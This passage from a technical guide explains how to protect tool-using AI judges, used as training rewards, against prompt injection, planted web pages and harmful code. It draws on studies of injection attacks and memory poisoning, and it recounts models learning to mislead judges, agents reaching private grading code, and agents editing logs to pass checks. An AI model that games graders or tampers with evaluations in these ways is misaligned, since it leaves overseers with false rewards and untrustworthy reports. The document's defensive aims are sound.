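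Saving tool results also reduces fees and delay. SAURON looks up an account once and uses the result for every requirement in the same group. This is fairly safe within one investigation of a finished run, because the state should not change. A web page or database result saved on an earlier day or during an earlier run may be out of date, and a mistake in it will affect every verdict that relies on it.

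A judge can also reuse its checks. VeriCUA can apply the checks it wrote for one run to other attempts at the same task, provided the application still stores its data the same way. If writing the checks takes 50 of the 100 seconds in a pass, judging eight attempts takes 450 seconds of work instead of 800. Reuse suits reinforcement learning, where a model often makes several attempts at each task. But a faulty check gives the same wrong result on every attempt that triggers the fault, and training will reward the model for exploiting it. The team should test a check on known successes and failures before reusing it, and write a new one when the application changes.

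## Protecting a judge that reads and runs untrusted material

A judge with tools reads text and runs programs from the systems it is grading, and it may also read web pages written by strangers. Some of this material may contain a prompt injection, which is text that a model wrongly treats as an instruction. A page without an injection can still mislead the judge with false claims, and a program can do damage as soon as the judge runs it. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026) screened 863 works and found 45 relevant to the security of language-model judges. Most earlier surveys of judges mentioned security briefly or not at all.

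Suppose a team is training a model to write short reports on city air quality, each with a Python script that calculates its figures. The judge searches the web to check each report's claims and runs the script to check the figures. It then gives the report a score from 0 to 1, which the team uses as the training reward.

### What each channel can damage

| What the judge handles | How the verdict can go wrong | Harm outside the evaluation |
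|---|---|---|
| The candidate's text | The judge obeys a request for a high score or believes a false claim of success | None, unless the judge has tools that can act |
| Retrieved pages | The judge accepts planted facts | The judge puts private material into its next search query |
| Files and logs | An edited log hides what the candidate did | The judge copies a password from a file into its report |
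| Executed code | The program reads the answers or changes the score | The program deletes files or contacts other machines |
| Tools that write or send | The judge changes the state it was supposed to inspect | The judge sends a message or deletes a record |

If the team notices a wrong score in time, it can delete the score and judge the report again, but it can't take back a sent email or a leaked password.

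A judge can cause harm by running a script that has no malicious intent behind it. Suppose a script ends by emailing a report to 4,000 subscribers, as the user asked. The judge runs the script to check an average, and every subscriber gets a second copy. Even a judge that resisted every injection would make this mistake. Running the script on a machine that can't send email would prevent it, and would also stop a script that tried to send out stolen data.

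### What studies of judges have measured

*To Jev or Not to Jev* tested text-only judges on 300 pairs of answers in which the wrong answer included a note to the evaluator. All the judges had instructions to ignore claims about grading. The note reversed 0.4% to 2.3% of the correct verdicts by strong general models, but 77.3% of those by a small model, Qwen3.5-4B. Among 14 models that, like JEV, return only probabilities, the note reversed at most 4.7% of correct verdicts for five and 16.7% to 49.0% for the other nine.

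The strong models may have done well partly because the note made them suspicious. Claude Haiku 5.5 was right on 74.6% of the pairs without the note and 88.1% with it. Suspicion always helped in this test because the note appeared only in wrong answers. A suspicious judge might mark down an honest report that quoted a similar note from a web page.

A team that sends only uncertain cases to a stronger judge also has to consider how easily a note can mislead the first judge. The note reversed 23.3% of Jev 1.14's correct verdicts but only 4.7% of pplx-decider 1.2's.

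Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *GPE*, tested fact-checking judges. Each judge received a claim and three documents, and chose one of six labels: true, false, three grades in between, or uncertain. The researchers then replaced one, two or all three documents. Some replacements looked like ordinary sources but had key facts changed, and others contained an instruction to choose a particular label. The table shows how often judges running on GPT-5.4 chose exactly the right label for 638 claims.

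| Method | Original documents | One with altered facts | Three with altered facts | One with an instruction | Three with an instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single call | 50.2% | 38.7% | 18.2% | 40.9% | 1.9% |
| RAFTS, which argues both sides | 51.7% | 9.2% | 9.1% | 22.3% | 14.6% |
| SAFE, which checks separate facts | 49.2% | 16.8% | 4.4% | 27.1% | 2.8% |
| STEEL, which assesses evidence in stages | 53.9% | 32.9% | 6.3% | 52.5% | 42.8% |

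One embedded instruction hardly affected STEEL, but it dropped 21 points when one document contained altered facts. A judge that ignores embedded instructions may therefore still rely on altered facts. SAFE's method of checking facts one at a time gave no protection because it compared each fact with the same altered documents. With one altered document, the single call was the most accurate method on both models Wang and colleagues tried.

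Choosing among six labels is a strict test, and the judges labeled only about half the claims correctly even with the original documents. They also couldn't search for more evidence. A judge with live search is unlikely to find only false pages on a well-covered subject, but it might on an obscure one.

### What studies of other agents have measured

Several 2026 studies tested search agents, which look for information to answer a question rather than to grade work. In one of them, *The Synthetic Web*, the accuracy of six frontier models collapsed when a single plausible false article appeared at the top of the search results. The agents could have found true pages but did little extra searching.

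*Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning* (2026) tested ten agents on false claims about products. The agents had more trouble recognising planted pages as false when the pages seemed to confirm one another, even though the number of pages stayed the same. Warning the agents in the prompt made them check more carefully, but agents that had already accepted a false claim often failed to correct it even after checking.

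True information can mislead an agent too. *Lazy Grounding* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) added factual documents that answered a slightly different question from the one asked. Accuracy fell by an average of 5.9 points across 12 combinations of model and benchmark, and by 17.3 points in the worst case. In the air-quality example, the judge might find a correct reading for the right city but the wrong year. Filtering out false pages would not prevent this mistake.

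*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that take actions. In a public competition, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models from around 2025. An attempt usually counted as a success only if the agent took a harmful action and its final reply didn't reveal it. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants could see the agent's whole conversation before writing their text, so Dziemian and colleagues describe the results as an upper bound on vulnerability within a single turn, not as an estimate of how often attacks happen in practice.

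*INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on command-line tasks, with injections in places such as files and program output. On average, 19.6% of the runs were compromised, according to a model that read the records. GPT-5 completed the user's task in 94.3% of the attacked runs, but 26.3% of its runs were compromised, so completing the task did not show that a run was safe.

These studies tested other agents, and none reports how often injection succeeds against judges. The agents usually failed by taking a harmful action, while a judge can fail by changing a single number, and one failure may be easier to cause than the other. Success rates also don't carry over reliably between harnesses. When Nguyen and colleagues repeated successful attacks on the same models and tasks in two other harnesses, only 22.4% worked again. Planted pages could mislead a judge that searches,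 just as they mislead a search agent, but the size of the effect has to be measured on judges.

### Why training on the verdicts adds pressure

In a one-off evaluation, a flaw in the judge affects only the candidates that happen to trigger it, but in reinforcement learning the model can learn to exploit the flaw without knowing about it or intending to.

Suppose the air-quality judge mistakenly accepts a claim whenever the cited page is too slow to load. The model writes eight reports. One cites slow pages and scores 1, while the other seven average 0.6, so the group average is 0.65. Because the report citing slow pages scored above that average, training makes similar reports more likely, and later batches cite more slow pages. This error keeps pushing the model in the same direction, whereas much of the effect of random scoring errors would cancel out because they would favour different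 kinds of report on different occasions.

Liu, Yu and colleagues observed this with text-only judges in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026). They trained small judges to imitate a larger one, gpt-oss-120b, and then trained other models on the small judges' scores. When the small judges scored without reasoning first, the scores they gave the trained models kept rising while the scores from gpt-oss-120b fell. A team could notice this problem by comparing the two sets of scores.

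When the judges reasoned before scoring, the larger judge also gave high scores, but the models had learned to get them by writing replies that misled both judges. GPT-4.1, the judge in a public creative-writing test, preferred the replies of one such model, with only 8 billion parameters, to those of Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time. Liu and colleagues had already added rules against such replies to the judges' prompts.

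A second, stronger model is therefore not enough to check the first. The team also needs people to read some of the highest-scoring attempts, because exploited errors will be concentrated there. People reading the air-quality model's reports might notice that they were citing more and more pages that wouldn't load.

### Why an instruction is not a boundary

A common first defence is to tell the judge to ignore any commands in the material it reads. This helps, but the judge receives this instruction and the untrusted material in the same input, and only its training inclines it to follow the instruction over the commands in the material. By contrast, if the judge's account doesn't have permission to delete a file, the operating system will refuse a request to delete it, whatever the judge has read.

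Nguyen and colleagues measured how much such instructions help terminal agents, using attacks and tasks on which agents were especially vulnerable. The table shows the average share of compromised runs across five models.

| Defence | Runs compromised |
|---|---|
| None | 58.2% |
| Instruction to ignore embedded commands | 14.3% |
| Labels marking where each piece of outside material begins and ends | 25.7% |
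| Rewording the material | 41.9% |
| Separate models that screen for unsafe text | about 44% |

The instruction worked best, but about one run in seven was still compromised. The instruction also changed task completion, which rose by 8.6 points for GPT-4o mini and fell by 16.9 for Gemma 3 12B. Rewording made two of the five models more vulnerable. For most of the models, the tests of the instruction, labels and rewording covered only seven of the ten tasks, so small differences between rows mean little.

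Even a low failure rate adds up when a candidate can keep trying. If each attempt has a chance $p$ of succeeding and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of $n$ attempts succeeds is

$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

With $p = 0.5\%$ and $n = 500$, this is 92%. Training can involve far more than 500 attempts, and it reinforces the ones that work.

### Limiting what the judge can do

Limiting the judge's permissions is the strongest protection because it doesn't depend on how the judge behaves. If the judge only needs to inspect a database, its account should be able to read the relevant tables and nothing else. When a check requires an action, such as pressing a "delete account" button, the judge can do this on a disposable copy.

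Read-only access doesn't keep information private if the judge can also search the web. Search queries go to another company's server, so a judge that can read a password can also send it out in a query. The team should keep secrets away from the judge, or give file access and web access to separate processes.

Each candidate's code should run in a new sandbox, so that one program can't leave files that affect the next. The sandbox should have no network connection, no passwords, and limits on time and memory. Some programs can't run without a network, so the team may need to install libraries beforehand or supply saved copies of the data. Sandboxes can have security flaws, which is another reason to keep valuable material off the machine.

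The answers, the rubric and the software that records scores should be on a different system from the candidate's code. In July 2026, agents at OpenAI reached private grading code and changed evaluation settings, according to the company's account quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (November 2026).

*Singularity-Bench* (Zhou, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of separation on tasks in which agents build AI systems. The researchers told models to cheat and found that a widely used evaluation framework was vulnerable on all six tasks. Adding a language-model judge that inspected every file didn't solve the problem, because agents could edit the logs that the judge relied on, and the judge sometimes accepted an innocent explanation that an agent had left in its files.

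Their replacement, Breakwater, adds five safeguards:

- It compares the system's programs before and after the agent's work and rejects the run if they differ.
- It controls which outside models the agent can call.
- It stops everything the agent has left running before grading starts.
- It keeps a log that the agent can neither read nor change.
- It runs the agent's code in a restricted container, separate from the grader.

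Breakwater caught every attack listed in the paper. This is encouraging, but the same team chose the attacks and designed the defences, so the result doesn't show how well Breakwater would do against attacks they hadn't thought of.

The judge should also start each case without memories of earlier ones. *MemSecBench* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested agents with long-term memory, not judges. Malicious content stayed in memory in 84.2% of cases, and in 50.3% it caused harm in a later task. When asked to repair a poisoned memory, the agents removed the bad content and kept the good in only 56.1% of cases. Clearing a judge's memory after every case is simpler than repairing it.

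### Limiting what the judge believes

A judge confined in this way can still be wrong, but cleaning the material before the judge reads it removes some risks. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) proposes converting grant applications to plain, visible text, without hidden layers or comments. Software flags passages that look like instructions to the evaluator and records everything it removes, so an auditor can compare the cleaned version with the original. A human panel makes the final decision.

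The proposal has no experimental results, and Bicakci describes prompt injection as an open problem. Cleaning can't detect a well-written false claim, and it may remove legitimate content, such as a quotation in an application about computer security. Keeping the original lets a person correct that mistake.

Results for terminal agents suggest that labelling outside material as data helps, but the model still reads the labelled text. A stronger version divides the work between two model calls. The first reads a page and fills in a short form with the figure, date, place and supporting passage. The second sees only the form and decides, though the form can still contain a false figure. STEEL also keeps its final decision separate from the raw documents, and Wang and colleagues think this partly explains its resistance to embedded instructions.

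The harness can also require every finding to cite something the judge read, as VeriCUA does. Similarly, the judge in *MemSecBench* may cite only approved records for each question, and software checks the citations before accepting a verdict. The judge agreed with two human annotators on 90.6% and 91.8% of 500 labels. Such rules prevent invented evidence, but they still allow the judge to cite a planted page that it read.

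Independent sources are the main defence against planted facts. To check a news article's claim about air quality, for example, the judge could compare it with the monitoring agency's data for the same city, pollutant and period. If only one source covers the subject, the judge may have to leave the claim unresolved.

People should review cases where sources conflict, the cleaning software has flagged something, or judges disagree. Using several models can help find these cases. Nguyen and colleagues compared automated and human judgements of whether a run had been compromised. Agreement with the human judgements, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.53 for GPT-4o mini alone, which tended to miss compromised runs, and 0.92 for a panel of models from three companies. Reviewers should decide before they read the judge's explanation, because it could sway them, as it may have swayed the Universal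 Verifier's annotators.

### Setting up the air-quality judge

The team could combine these defences as follows:

1. Software saves the original report and makes a cleaned copy for the judge.
2. A model call splits the copy into claims and writes a search query for each. It has no access to the script, private files or scores.
3. A search service returns pages, and software saves each page with its address and the time. The service can't log in to sites or submit forms.
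4. Another model call, with no tools, reads each page and fills in the form.
5. The script runs in a fresh sandbox that holds only its data and libraries. Software copies out the calculated figures and deletes the sandbox.
6. A final model call compares the claims, forms and figures with the rubric. It has no tools, and it must cite a saved page or a script result for every finding.
7. Separate software checks the citations and records the score. If an important claim lacks two independent sources, or its sources conflict, the case goes to a person.

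If a retrieved page contains an instruction to send the report's data somewhere, the call that reads the page has no way to send it and can at worst fill in the form wrongly. If the script tries to email its subscribers, the attempt fails because the sandbox has no network connection. The judge can still give the wrong score if two planted pages agree and look independent, or if a true reading comes from the wrong monitoring station.

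This design also makes the judge less agentic, because it can't go back and search for an explanation if the script's output looks odd. The team could allow another round of searching, but a model call that has seen the candidate's output would then write the queries, so the team would have to restrict their contents.

### A test before deployment

The team should first test the permissions without a model. It replaces each model call with a simple program that tries every forbidden action, such as opening the answer file, changing a score, contacting an outside address or reading another candidate's work. It also runs a script that tries the same actions from inside the sandbox. Every attempt should fail and appear in the log. If one succeeds, the team has to fix the permissions, even if the real judge has never tried that action.

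The next test measures the verdicts, using 100 reports with known labels, half good and half bad. The team makes three altered copies of each report. One has a harmless planted instruction in the report, another has one in a retrieved page, and the third comes with a realistic page that contains a false fact. Someone who didn't build the judge should write this material, vary the wording and revise it after seeing the first results. The planted material should push scores up on bad reports and down on good ones, so that a judge can't do well just by marking down anything suspicious.

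The judge scores the originals twice, to show how often verdicts change by chance, and each altered copy once. For each type of planted material, the team counts the correct verdicts that became wrong, the forbidden actions, and the cases that went to a person. The team also compares accuracy on the originals with and without the defences, because a defence can make the judge worse at ordinary work.

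Even if none of $n$ independent trials fails, the true failure rate could be as high as about $3/n$, at 95% confidence. For 300 trials that is 1%, or up to 1,000 wrong verdicts out of 100,000 in a training run. The three copies of each report aren't fully independent, so the real uncertainty is larger. The team should decide beforehand what failure rate it can accept, and repeat both tests whenever the judge's model, prompt, harness or tools change. During training, it should regularly add new planted cases and have people read the highest-scoring reports, because the model being trained may find errors that the testers missed.
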